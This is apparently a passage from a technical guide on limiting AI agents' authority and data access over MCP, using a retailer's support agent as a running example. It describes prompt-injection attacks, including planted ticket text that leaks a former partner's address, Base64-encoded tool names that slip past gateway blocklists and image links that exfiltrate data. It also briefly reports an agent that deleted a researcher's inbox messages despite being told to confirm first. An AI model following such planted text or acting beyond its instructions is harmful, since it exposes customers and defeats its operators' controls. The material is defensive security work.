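Most of the other instances test whether the gateway can contain a manipulated agent. In the harshest test, Muruaga assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model and inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. Data theft succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the gateway, depending on the attack and the simulated workplace, and in none with it. The gateway also cut the success rate of attacks that destroy data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of those that manipulate it from 90.5% to 12.1%.

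The share of legitimate tasks that agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved sensitive actions and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them all.

The protection also depends on the list of forbidden combinations being complete. On another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. Harmful actions that needed only one permitted call succeeded 60.4% of the time even with the full list. Muruaga acknowledges that the benchmarks are synthetic, that there is no data from live deployments, and that an attacker can split forbidden steps across two sessions.

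*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) stores delegation as relations in a central authorization engine. For ticket 4821, the engine would record that Alice may read the order, that she delegated to the support agent, and that the support agent delegated to the order checker. An agent gets access only if it meets both of these conditions:

```
agents allowed = agents with an active session in the right scope
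                 ∩ agents reachable from a person who has access
```

The engine checks this on every request, so if an administrator deletes Alice's delegation to the support agent, the order checker also fails its next check unless another valid chain connects it to someone with access. Ibrahim and Li prove that every agent the engine allows has an authorised person at the start of its chain, a valid path from that person, and a session in the right scope.

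Ibrahim and Li's proof does not establish that each agent has less authority than the one before it. The order checker could have the same access to the customer's documents as the support agent and still meet all three conditions. They leave a formal treatment of attenuation, the narrowing of authority at each step, to future work because what counts as narrower differs between systems.

They tested speed with OpenFGA, an open-source authorization engine, on 13 artificial data sets modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest held about 786,000 relations, and even there the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. With the agent rules, the average check took up to 2.2 times as long as without them, which suggests that some checks were much slower. The tests ran on a single machine and did not measure resistance to attack.

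### The IETF drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is working on several additions to them. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each version expires after six months, so a draft's existence shows little about how much support it has.

The most advanced draft is *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026). Revision 11, dated 30 July 2026, has the working group's consensus but still needs a write-up. The group aims to submit it in December 2026 to the committee that approves standards.

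A transaction token carries the user's identity and details of the original request through a company's internal services. At the retailer, the database server would exchange the order checker's access token for a transaction token that contains the order number. A signature protects these details from being changed, so the order system could compare the order number in the token with the one in the call and refuse the call if they differ.

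In the basic flow, however, every later service receives the same transaction token, so authority doesn't shrink at each hop. The draft also permits a transaction token to outlast the access token it is based on, which would break the attenuation rule's time limit. The retailer can set a stricter policy in the service that issues transaction tokens. These tokens work only inside one trust domain (a group of systems under common security policies), so they couldn't cover the outside parcel-tracking company.

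*Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports an open-source implementation of this draft and a related draft on passing identity between domains, so developers can already try both.

Other proposals come from individual authors and deal with agents more directly:

- *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) separates the agent performing an action from the person or system that started it. Raut, who works at Amazon, put these into two new fields called `actor` and `principal` in the April version. The May version expired on 23 November.
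- *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would make different kinds of token use the `act` claim in the same way. As McGuinness explains, `client_id` identifies only the registered client. At the retailer that is the support console, so an order system that read only this claim couldn't distinguish the support agent from the order checker. The April version expired on 1 November.
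- *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check a chain of actors, some of which disclose only part of it. That would let the retailer hide its internal agents from an outside company. The June version expires on 17 December.

A broader draft called AIMS combines existing standards into one model for agent identity, but its security sections were still marked "TODO" when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April. A company that delegates authority between agents today can build on RFC 8693, but it has to write most of the agent-specific rules itself.

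### Extending OAuth or adopting a new format

Researchers disagree about whether these extensions will be enough. Otsuka and colleagues consider OAuth only a partial solution for agents because it handles one hop of delegation well but not several. Ibrahim and Li argue that a token's contents are fixed once issued, while agents invent actions that nobody listed in a scope. The point about unlisted actions is weak for the retailer, which wants to refuse them. The point about fixed contents is stronger, although a token that lasts five minutes can't be out of date for long.

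The token exchange standard provides nested `act` claims to record the original chain of delegation, so Prakash is wrong to write that token exchange leaves no record of it. Prasad and colleagues more accurately write that the standard lacks common rules for extending and validating the chain. Two vendors that both support token exchange may therefore be unable to check each other's chains.

The case for a new format is strongest when a delegation chain extends outside the company. Suppose the parcel-tracking company runs an agent that starts helper agents, and one of them needs to query the retailer's order system. The retailer's authorization server has no record of that helper. The parcel company's authorization server could issue the helper a token, but the retailer would have to trust that server to narrow the authority correctly. With a Biscuit token, the order system could verify every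 restriction itself, whoever added it.

Supporters of OAuth can answer that it mostly lacks agreed conventions, which the drafts could supply. MCP's authorization scheme already uses OAuth, and companies have staff who know how to run it. An authorization server can also stop issuing tokens to an agent once someone suspends it, whereas an offline token keeps working until it expires unless the receiving service checks for revocation. A new format would still require trust between companies, because the order system's operator would have to know whose public key to accept and what each restriction means.

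The two camps disagree less than their criticisms suggest. Prakash considers OAuth the better choice for ordinary sign-in within one domain and presents the new protocol as a complement to OAuth. Muruaga's gateway starts from an OAuth grant, and Ibrahim and Li's engine can accept delegations from OAuth tokens.

For ticket 4821, every program in the chain uses the retailer's own authorization server, so token exchange is enough if that server applies the attenuation rule. But until both companies support a format that lets the retailer check each restriction, the retailer can give the parcel company's agent a tracking number and a few minutes of access, without permission to delegate further. The parcel company could still pass the tracking number to its own helpers, but the retailer's order system would refuse their calls.

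## Limiting which tools an agent may call, and with what arguments

Each hand-off can only narrow the authority the support agent starts with, so the retailer has to choose that starting set carefully. Carol's record lists four tools. Turning her list into working limits takes five steps:

1. List every tool on each server, including any the server hides from the agent's current token.
2. Sort the tools into reads, reversible writes, and irreversible or outward actions.
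3. Expose only the tools the task needs.
4. Give the remaining tools separate scopes, and keep those scopes out of the agent's token.
5. Restrict the arguments the agent may use with the tools it keeps.

### Sorting tools by effect

A reversible write is one the retailer can undo from its own records, such as closing a ticket, or changing a customer's address if the database keeps the old one. An outward action, such as sending an e-mail, affects someone outside the company, and nobody can undo it.

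Servers can attach hints that help sort their tools. A March post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes four: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems. Many servers omit these hints, in which case each defaults to its riskiest value.

A dishonest server operator can label a deletion tool as read-only, so clients must not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. Even when the hints are accurate, a host that runs read-only tools without confirmation would let the agent export all 200,000 customers' records, because `export_customers` only reads data.

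A language model can do a first sort of tools by the actions they perform, but someone has to check it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared a model's labels with those of human annotators on 100 MCP tools. The labels matched on the main action for 90% of the tools and on the full set of actions for 69%. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the model might do better on an ordinary server. The model and the annotators saw only each tool's name, description and argument schema, so neither could detect behaviour that the description left out.

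The sorting and the later steps produce this table for the support agent. For a blocked tool, the last column gives the rule that would apply if someone approved the tool.

| Tool | Effect | Scope | Support agent | Argument rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Read | `tickets:read` | Allowed | The ticket the user has open |
| `search_tickets` | Read | `tickets:search` | Blocked | Open tickets only |
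| `add_note` | Reversible write | `tickets:note` | Blocked | The ticket the user has open |
| `assign_ticket` | Reversible write | `tickets:assign` | Blocked | Only to support staff |
| `close_ticket` | Reversible write | `tickets:close` | Blocked | The ticket the user has open |
| `delete_ticket` | Irreversible | `tickets:delete` | Blocked | No agent may call it |
| `read_customer` | Read | `customers:read` | Allowed | The customer on the ticket |
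| `read_order` | Read | `orders:read` | Allowed | That customer's orders |
| `search_customers` | Read | `customers:search` | Blocked | The user's region, 20 results at most |
| `export_customers` | Read, in bulk | `customers:export` | Blocked | No agent may call it |
| `update_customer` | Reversible write | `customers:update` | Blocked | Contact details of the customer on the ticket |
| `issue_refund` | Irreversible | `refunds:issue` | Blocked | An order on the ticket, up to the price paid |
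| `delete_customer` | Irreversible | `customers:delete` | Blocked | No agent may call it |
| `draft_email` | Reversible write | `mail:draft` | Allowed | To the customer on the ticket |
| `search_mailbox` | Read | `mail:search` | Blocked | Messages to or from that customer |
| `send_email` | Outward | `mail:send` | Blocked | To the customer on the ticket |
| `forward_email` | Outward | `mail:forward` | Blocked | No agent may call it |
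| `delete_email` | Irreversible | `mail:delete` | Blocked | No agent may call it |

`read_order` has its own scope so that the order checker can call it without also getting access to `read_customer`. The ticket sorter can likewise receive only `tickets:search` and `tickets:assign`. A wildcard such as `customers:*` would undo this separation.

The server has to refuse calls to blocked tools even when they are hidden from the model, because planted text can still mention `delete_ticket` by name.

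### Step-up authorization

Suppose Carol approves `add_note`, so that the agent can save its recommendation on the ticket. Alice's token for the ticket server carries only `tickets:read`. When the agent tries to add the note, the server refuses and names the missing scope, which is called a scope challenge:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="tickets:note",
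  resource_metadata="https://tickets.retailer.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The client adds `tickets:note` to the scopes it has already requested, takes Alice through the authorization flow again and repeats the call with the new token. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client should retry only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

The server should name every scope the operation needs in one challenge, because otherwise Alice gets a series of consent screens. The Model Context Protocol security guide also recommends including scopes that are commonly used together. The database server could therefore request `customers:read` and `orders:read` in its first challenge.

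A badly configured gateway can break this process by stripping the `WWW-Authenticate` header, which specifies the scope the client needs to request (Körbächer, *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, 2026).

Step-up can also help an attacker. If planted text leads the model to call `issue_refund`, the server refuses the call and names the scope it requires, `refunds:issue`. The client then asks Alice to grant that scope, and the request looks reasonable because she is working on a refund. The authorization server should therefore reject any scope outside Carol's record without showing Alice a consent screen.

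### Clients that request too much

Two of the protocol's recommendations work against least privilege. The first tells a client to request every advertised scope when the server gives it no guidance. The server's operator can avoid this by naming the needed scopes in the first refusal and advertising only the basic ones. If the server advertises no scopes, the client omits the scope from its request, so the authorization server's default must also be narrow.

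The authorization server may issue fewer scopes than the client requested, which lets the retailer enforce Carol's list whatever the client requests. The retailer controls neither the outside parcel-tracking server nor that server's authorization server, but it can configure its own host to request a fixed set of scopes.

The second recommendation is that, during step-up, clients request the scopes they already have along with the new ones. A challenge may name only the missing scope, and a client that requested that scope alone could lose the others. Alice's token therefore grows with each unusual task and doesn't shrink afterwards, so by Friday it could carry every scope she needed that week.

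The union also includes scopes the client previously *requested*, whether or not they were granted. If the authorization server declines `customers:export` once, the client may request it again with every later step-up, so the server has to apply the limit each time.

The retailer runs its own host, so it can set the host to discard the accumulated scopes when Alice closes a ticket and start the next ticket with the basic set. The host must also discard the refresh token, or the client could use it to renew the larger grant. For a risky scope, the host could get a second token that carries only that scope, use it for one call and discard it. This departs from the recommended union of scopes, and an off-the-shelf client probably won't do it. With either method, Alice will see more consent screens.

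### Why scopes cannot limit recipients

Suppose Carol later lets the agent send routine replies. A token with the `mail:send` scope would let the agent write to any address. The e-mail server can check that the token contains the scope, but the scope cannot specify "only to this customer". Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem in a case where a user approves one recipient and one text, but the system issues a general permission to send mail. The mail service then correctly validates a credential that contains neither limit.

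The retailer could create a separate `mail:send` scope for each customer, but that would mean 200,000 scopes. With Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), the client can send structured details instead:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "customer_reply",
  "locations": ["https://mail.retailer.example/mcp"],
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "customer@example.com",
  "ticket": "4821"}]
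```

The authorization server can show these details to Alice and include them in the token. The e-mail server then has to check that the recipient in the call matches the one in the token. MCP's authorization specification doesn't list this extension among the standards it builds on, so the retailer would need to add support to its own client and servers. Each ticket would also need a new token.

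### A policy rule for one e-mail

AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, takes a different approach. An enforcement point, the component that allows or blocks a tool call before it takes effect, sends the details of each call to a separate policy service, which returns a decision. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, a draft from February, adapt this to MCP. The server adds a mapping to each tool's definition that tells the enforcement point where to find the details. For `send_email` it could be:

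```
"x-coaz-mapping": {
  "subject":  [{"type": "'user'", "id": "token.sub"}],
  "resource": [{"type": "'email_address'", "id": "params.arguments.to"}],
  "context":  [{"agent": "token.act.sub", "ticket": "token.ticket"}]}
```

Values that begin with `token` come from the verified access token, and values that begin with `params` come from the call. The action defaults to the tool's name. The enforcement point fills in the mapping and sends this to the policy service:

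```
{"subject":  {"type": "user", "id": "alice"},
 "action":   {"name": "send_email"},
 "resource": {"type": "email_address", "id": "customer@example.com"},
 "context":  {"agent": "support-agent", "ticket": "4821"}}
```

AuthZEN leaves the rule itself to the policy service. In plain notation, the full rule is:

```
allow send_email when
      context.agent = "support-agent"
  and ticket[context.ticket].status = "open"
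  and ticket[context.ticket].assigned_to = subject.id
  and ticket[context.ticket].customer_email = resource.id
otherwise deny
```

The mapping above takes the ticket number from the token. In the draft's own example, a similar case number comes from the call's arguments, which the model writes. If the ticket number came from there too, an attacker with their own ticket in Alice's queue could plant text telling the agent to use that ticket's number and address. The agent would then send the first customer's details to the attacker, and the call would meet every condition. `ticket` is not a standard claim, so the retailer's authorization server has to add it to the token when Alice opens the ticket.

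The rule also checks only the `to` field. If `send_email` accepts copy recipients, planted text can lead the agent to copy the email to other addresses, so the tool's schema should reject every recipient field except `to`. A simpler design would replace the tool with one that takes only the text of the reply and always sends it to the customer on the ticket.

Under the draft, the enforcement point must block the call if the policy service denies it, returns an invalid response or can't be reached. If no component on the path reads the mapping, only the scopes apply. Because the server's operator writes the mapping, the retailer should write its own for the parcel company's server. The draft requires a `context` entry in every mapping, but its first example has none.

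### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding on each action rather than trusting an agent once it has connected. The decision can happen in several places, and each has a different view of the call:

| Where the check runs | What it can use | How a call can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Host, including its clients | Alice's request, the open ticket, and the tools and results from every server | A thief uses the token from another program |
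| Gateway | Calls from all agents to all remote servers | The caller connects to a server directly or uses a local one |
| MCP server | The verified token and all arguments of its own calls | Someone reaches the database with another credential, such as the key on the engineer's laptop |
| Database | Every query, whichever program sent it | The query arrives under a shared account that may read everything |

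Any limit that must still hold if a token is stolen belongs in the MCP server or the database. Only the host directly tracks which ticket Alice has open, so it has to pass that on in a form the other components can verify. The retailer can stop clients from bypassing the gateway by having its servers accept connections only from the gateway.

A gateway that reads only the tool-name header can allow or block a tool, hold a call for approval, or count calls to enforce a rate limit. A limit of 30 `read_customer` calls an hour would stretch the theft of all 200,000 records to about nine months, even though the header doesn't show which customers the calls concern.

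These decisions are safe only if the server rejects calls whose header and body name different tools. Revisions of the Model Context Protocol specification before July 2026 did not require this, so the specification advises gateways to refuse any request whose version header is missing or names an older revision.

Encoding creates another gap because clients can write header values in Base64, which represents text with a limited set of characters. Servers decode these values before comparing them, so `delete_ticket` can arrive as `=?base64?ZGVsZXRlX3RpY2tldA==?=`. A gateway with a list of forbidden names would miss it unless it also decodes the value. A list of permitted names is safer because the gateway rejects any value not on it. The rule should also specify the server, since two servers can each have a tool called `search`.

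Servers can copy selected arguments into headers, which would let the gateway check a customer number. The protocol doesn't allow decimal numbers in these headers, so a refund amount would have to be a whole number of cents. It also advises against copying personal data, because every system on the network path can read the headers. The check on an e-mail address therefore has to happen in the e-mail server, or in a gateway that reads the request body.

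### Approving and pinning tool descriptions

The fingerprint taken when a tool is approved covers its name, description and argument schema, and the host or gateway withholds the tool if any of these changes. The retailer should add the tool's hints to the fingerprint, because a host may skip a confirmation when the hints describe a tool as read-only. The fingerprint already covers the policy mapping and the marks that copy arguments into headers, because both are in the schema. If it didn't, removing one of those marks could disable a gateway rule without anyone noticing.

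Servers should notify subscribed clients when their tool list changes, but a hostile server can choose not to send the notice, so the host or gateway can't wait for one before comparing fingerprints. Under the July revision, servers can mark a tool list as safe for shared caches. Körbächer warns that a tampered description in such a cache reaches every client until the entry expires. The host or gateway should therefore compare fingerprints after the list is read from the cache, close to the model.

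Zhou and Zhang cover ETDI, a proposal to have providers sign each version of a tool's definition. A signature proves who published a definition and helps detect changes an intruder made on the way, but a provider can still sign a harmful update.

An approved description is also weak evidence of what a tool's code does. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) built eight malicious variants of real MCP tools without changing their descriptions and mixed them with eight benign tools. Using only the descriptions, their rules classified half of the 16 tools correctly, no better than guessing. Adding records of each tool's calls to the operating system raised accuracy to 81%, and running the tools against simulated services raised it to 88%.

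At that best level, the rules rejected six of the eight malicious tools and admitted the other two with restrictions, as they did all eight benign tools. When the source code was analysed as well, the rules rejected a seventh malicious tool but also two benign ones. Sixteen tools are too few for precise rates, but the gap between reading a tool's description and running it is large. Before approving the parcel company's tool, the retailer could at least test it with invented customer data and record where the data goes.

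Code can change after approval, too. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) proposes that a remote server prove what software it is running before each protected call. In its tests, OAuth alone blocked none of six kinds of misuse that occur after authorization, while the full system blocked all six. The full system raised the 95th-percentile response time from 12.20 to 15.34 milliseconds, a difference few users would notice, but this timing comes from a simulation on a local machine with 40 requests for each setup. The parcel company would also have to agree to provide the proof.

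### How well tool limits work in tests

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested rules on tool names and arguments. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without these rules and 1.0% with them. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rules cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents could still do their tasks on both.

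In Progent, a language model writes the rules for each task. For ticket 4821, the first set might allow only `read_ticket` with that number. Once the agent has read the ticket, the model proposes adding `read_customer` for the customer named in the ticket. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while any change that adds one needs approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

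So even if planted text fools the rule-writing model, the model can't add `issue_refund` without approval. This protection fails if the approver accepts a bad change, and it doesn't cover initial rules that were too broad. The retailer's refund task is the same every time, so Carol's team can write the rules by hand and avoid that risk.

*NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5% and 44.1% of the time against two models without the checks, and never with them. Across the whole benchmark, malicious calls got past the checks and counted as successful attacks only in the travel tasks, in 0.7% of tests for one model and 1.4% for the other.

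But the benchmark's count missed some harm. Planted text diverted payments to people the user had paid before, and in nine office tests the agent made deletions the attacker had ordered. A rule that limits refunds to orders on the ticket would have a similar gap, because planted text could still push the agent towards the largest refund the rule permits.

Strict rules can also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that allowed payments only to known recipients. When there was no attack, the gateway reduced task completion from 100% to 80% because it refused a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. No attack succeeded against either model without the gateway, so it could not reduce the number of successful attacks, although it blocked seven calls that the attacker wanted. These figures are rough because each condition had only 20 tests.

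A control can stop every attack by refusing harmless requests as well. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), full enforcement cut attack success from 18.5% to zero over 750 attack trials, but it also blocked every harmless privileged request that came from a user or a tool. A supplier that quotes an attack success rate should therefore also report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

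### When to ask a person

The support agent needs no approval prompts for its four permitted tools, because they only let it read one customer's data and write a draft. Alice approves the outcome when she decides on the refund and sends the reply. If employees had to confirm every call, one who handles 50 tickets a day would get at least 200 prompts, nearly all for reading records the ticket obviously requires.

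Prompts make more sense for irreversible and outward actions, and for changes that widen the agent's access. If Carol approved `issue_refund`, the prompt should show the order, the amount and the customer so that Alice can compare them with the ticket. Calls that no agent should make, such as `delete_customer`, should be blocked without a prompt.

When a tool call needs approval, the host or server has to hold it until someone answers, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway.

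A server can also ask for the confirmation itself. Supabase, a database company, plans to do this before queries that delete data, according to the Model Context Protocol project's release post. When the client repeats the call with Alice's answer, the server must check that the arguments haven't changed. Otherwise, Alice could approve a 20-dollar refund and the agent could submit one for 2,000 dollars. A compromised client could also forge her answer, since the answer passes through it. For large refunds, Alice should confirm on a page that the agent can't control.

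People approve many agent actions that they shouldn't. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. A model reviewed the actions for the third group.

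The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than separate approvals did. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, people had approved 133 when prompted. These figures imply that about 60% of the overreach got through with standing rules, and roughly 40% when people were asked to approve each action.

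The study is weak evidence for approval fatigue, since the group with more prompts did better and 18 actions can't show what happens after months of use. It is stronger evidence that prompts fail even when there are few of them. Support staff may catch more because they know their own tickets better than these participants knew a simulated day. But they also have a queue to clear, and nothing in the study suggests that a prompt would stop most of a busy team's unwanted refunds.

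## Limiting which data an agent may read and where it may send it

Suppose Carol approves `send_email` so that the support agent can answer routine tickets by itself. The e-mail server checks that each message goes only to the customer on the ticket. She also relaxes the rule for `read_customer` because some tickets concern gifts. The agent may now open the records of the customer who wrote the ticket and of anyone who received the order as a gift.

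Mallory once had a gift delivered to Erin, a former partner who has since moved. Mallory opens a ticket about that order and adds a line telling the agent to confirm Erin's current address in its reply. The agent does so. The database server allows the read because Erin received the gift, and the e-mail server allows the message because Mallory is the customer on the ticket. Neither server checks whether Mallory may receive Erin's address.

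The attack relies on private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, the combination Willison described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Removing any one of the three would stop the theft, but an agent that answers tickets needs them all. The retailer therefore needs a data boundary, a rule on which data an agent may read and where it may send that data. Enforcing this rule takes more than one control.

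### Limiting rows in the database

The scope `customers:read` covers all 200,000 customers, so something behind the token has to apply a narrower limit. Many databases can filter the rows of a table according to who is asking, a feature called row-level security. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the retailer's rule might be:

```
CREATE POLICY open_tickets ON customers FOR SELECT
USING (EXISTS (
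  SELECT 1 FROM tickets
  WHERE tickets.customer_id = customers.id
    AND tickets.assigned_to = current_setting('app.user')
    AND tickets.status = 'open'));
```

The rule assumes that the customer database holds a copy of the ticket assignments. Once an administrator turns on row-level security for the table, PostgreSQL adds the rule's condition to every query, including those from `export_customers`. If Alice has 50 open tickets, the agent can read at most 50 records for her. Adding the ticket number from her token to the condition would reduce that limit to one.

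The database server takes Alice's name from her verified token and puts it in `app.user`. It must set the value for one transaction only, because servers reuse database connections and Bob's next query could otherwise return Alice's rows. The `support-db` account must not own the table, because PostgreSQL exempts owners from row-level security rules by default.

This limit still holds if someone steals Alice's access token, but not if someone steals the key to `support-db`, because that thief can connect directly and set `app.user` to any name. Giving each user a separate database login would prevent that, but would create more accounts to manage.

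The same technique can separate tenants, which are organisations that share one system. If the retailer also ran this support system for other shops, each row would carry a shop's identifier, and the rule would compare it with the one in the verified token. Caches need the same separation, because a cache that stores records by customer number alone could return one shop's customer record to another shop. A fault of this general kind caused the exposure at Asana.

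For gifts, the retailer has to add a condition that lets the agent read the record of the recipient named on the order. Mallory then can't use the agent to look up strangers, but the agent can still read Erin's record.

### Removing fields before the model sees them

To answer a question about a gift, the agent needs the parcel's delivery status but not Erin's address, phone number or other orders. The database server can return just that status when the record belongs to someone other than the customer on the ticket. It has to remove the other fields before it sends the result, because telling the model to ignore them would still leave them in its context.

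The agent can often refer to data without seeing it. A reply to Erin could contain a placeholder such as `{delivery_address}`, which the e-mail server fills in after checking that she is the recipient. Zhou and Zhang discuss AirGapAgent, a research system that similarly limits the private data supplied to a conversation.

They also point out that the choice of plan affects how much data a task requires. To find out whether a parcel was damaged, the agent could read one delivery status, or it could export a month of deliveries and send them to an outside analysis service. Granting only the permissions the second plan needs would look like least privilege, even though the first plan answers the same question with far less data.

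Removing fields would stop Mallory's request as written, but it works less well on free text. The delivery status, which the agent is allowed to read, may include a courier's note saying "moved, left at 14 Mill Lane". Software that searches for addresses would catch only some of these notes.

### A separate context for each customer

Suppose an agent handles Erin's complaint in the morning and Mallory's ticket that afternoon in the same conversation. Erin's address is already in the model's context, so Mallory can obtain it. Row limits and field filters don't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need to query the database again.

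The host should therefore start each ticket with an empty context and discard the earlier results, including any summaries of them. Some agents keep notes between conversations, and the host should turn this feature off or store each customer's notes separately. Zhou and Zhang warn that a cached result can outlast the agent's access to its source. If Alice loses access to Erin's record at noon, a copy cached at 11 o'clock is still readable unless someone deletes it.

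This control keeps tickets apart, but a gift ticket brings two customers into one context by design.

### Limiting destinations

A destination allowlist names the places data may go and blocks all others. For the support agent, the list would contain the e-mail address on the customer's account, which the server should read from the database and not from the ticket. The agent should also be unable to change that address, because an attacker who could change it would control the list.

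E-mail is only one of the places an agent can send data. Zhou and Zhang distinguish permission to read a document from permission to transmit it, and note that a hosted service receives whatever the agent asks it to process. If another company hosts the retailer's model, that company receives every record in the context, so it belongs on the list of destinations. The parcel-tracking server also belongs on the list, with a rule that it may receive only tracking numbers.

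Links and images can also leak data. Planted text could make the agent add an image to its draft, with Erin's postcode in the image's web address. When Alice views the draft, her browser requests the image and sends the postcode to whoever runs that website. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating links to hosts outside the allowlist as public channels. The support console could avoid the problem by showing drafts as plain text.

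An allowlist doesn't check which data goes to an approved destination. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that where a company permits outgoing mail, planted text can still get an agent to send sensitive data in a plausible message. Mallory's address is on the list, so the allowlist would let the reply through.

### Tying state handles to the user

A state handle, such as a draft number, may give access to a customer's data, so the server should accept it only from the user who received it. The Model Context Protocol security guide recommends storing the work under a key that combines the user's identity with the handle. Alice's draft would have the key `alice:d-9f27c1`, with "alice" taken from her verified token. If Bob's agent presents `d-9f27c1`, the server looks for `bob:d-9f27c1`, finds nothing and refuses. The guide also recommends random handles, which are hard to guess, and says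 that making them expire can reduce the risk further. The keys can't separate users if the whole team shares one account, because every key would then begin with the same name.

Alice's own agent can still open any of her drafts. While it works on Mallory's ticket, planted text could make it open a draft from Erin's ticket. The retailer can prevent this by adding the ticket number from the token to the key, as in `alice:4821:d-9f27c1`.

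### Why roots never limited access

MCP once let a client send a server a list of "roots", the directories and files the client considered relevant. The list did not limit what the server could read, though an engineer who listed `file:///home/engineer/support-test` might assume that a local server could read nothing else.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026), servers should respect the listed roots, but the protocol does not force them to. A local server running under the engineer's account could still open any file the engineer could. Roots also had to be file addresses, so they could not describe rows in a customer database.

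The July 2026 revision deprecated roots, which will stay in the specification for at least twelve months. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) gave three reasons: few clients supported roots, servers didn't have to obey them, and clearer alternatives existed, such as naming the directory in a tool's arguments or the server's configuration. Van Gent also expected a small security gain, because roots told servers how the user's files were laid out.

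Those alternatives don't enforce a limit by themselves either, because a malicious server can ignore a directory in its arguments as easily as it can ignore a root. To confine the server, the engineer has to run it under a separate system account or in a container that can open only the test directory.

### Labels that follow the data

The controls so far check either what the agent reads or where it sends data. Mallory's attack succeeds because nothing connects the two. Information-flow tracking connects them by attaching labels to data and carrying the labels along as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses one label for trustworthiness and another for confidentiality. The confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data.

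A result inherits its labels from everything that went into it:

```
trust(result)   = trusted only if every input is trusted
readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ ...
```

The symbol ∩ means the people who appear on both lists. The inheritance is deliberately cautious, because nobody can tell exactly which words in its context a model used. Before a tool sends data out, ordinary code outside the model applies a rule such as this one, from Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*:

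```
allow the send if  trust(context) = trusted
               or  recipients ⊆ readers(message)
```

For Mallory's ticket, the labels are:

| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Mallory's ticket | Untrusted | Alice, Mallory |
| Erin's record | Trusted | Alice, Erin |
| The reply | Untrusted | Alice |

Only Alice is on the reader lists of both the ticket and Erin's record, so only she may read the reply. The agent proposes to send it to Mallory. The context is untrusted because it contains Mallory's ticket, and Mallory isn't a permitted reader. Both conditions fail, so the code blocks the message or asks Alice for approval. Microsoft suggests that the approval prompt show which data would go to whom. This would give Alice more information to judge by than a request to approve an e-mail.

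If a reply draws only on Mallory's ticket and order, its permitted readers are Alice and Mallory. It can therefore go out without approval, even though the ticket is untrusted.

The rule also catches accidental leaks. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent answering a user's e-mail has read a preview of quarterly sales from one colleague and a question from another who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. The combined reader list contains only the user, so the agent can't send its answer to the second colleague without approval.

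Some of this is available now. Microsoft released information-flow tracking for its Agent Framework in May 2026 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). It has also worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server. The labels go in MCP's general metadata fields, because the protocol has no standard for them yet. Microsoft offers an experimental gateway for servers without labels. To use it, the retailer would have to specify the structure of each tool's results, write a function that labels them and choose a policy.

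These limits depend on correct labels. GitHub's server marks everything in a private repository as trusted, including any instruction someone has planted there. At the retailer, most of Erin's record is the company's own data, but she typed the delivery instructions herself, so that field needs an "untrusted" label.

### Planning without reading the untrusted text

Cautious labels create a practical problem. Once the agent reads a ticket, its whole context is untrusted, and a rule that requires a trusted context will block every consequential action from then on. One answer is to divide the work between two models, a design that Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL, a system from 2025, implements it in the way that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. One model sees Alice's request but not the ticket, and writes a short program:

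```
ticket = read_ticket("4821")
order  = read_order(ticket.order_id)
reply  = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", ticket.text, order.status)
draft_email(ticket.customer_email, reply)
```

An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call. The second, quarantined model reads the ticket but has no tools. Planted text can therefore spoil the wording of the reply, but it can't add a call to `read_customer`.

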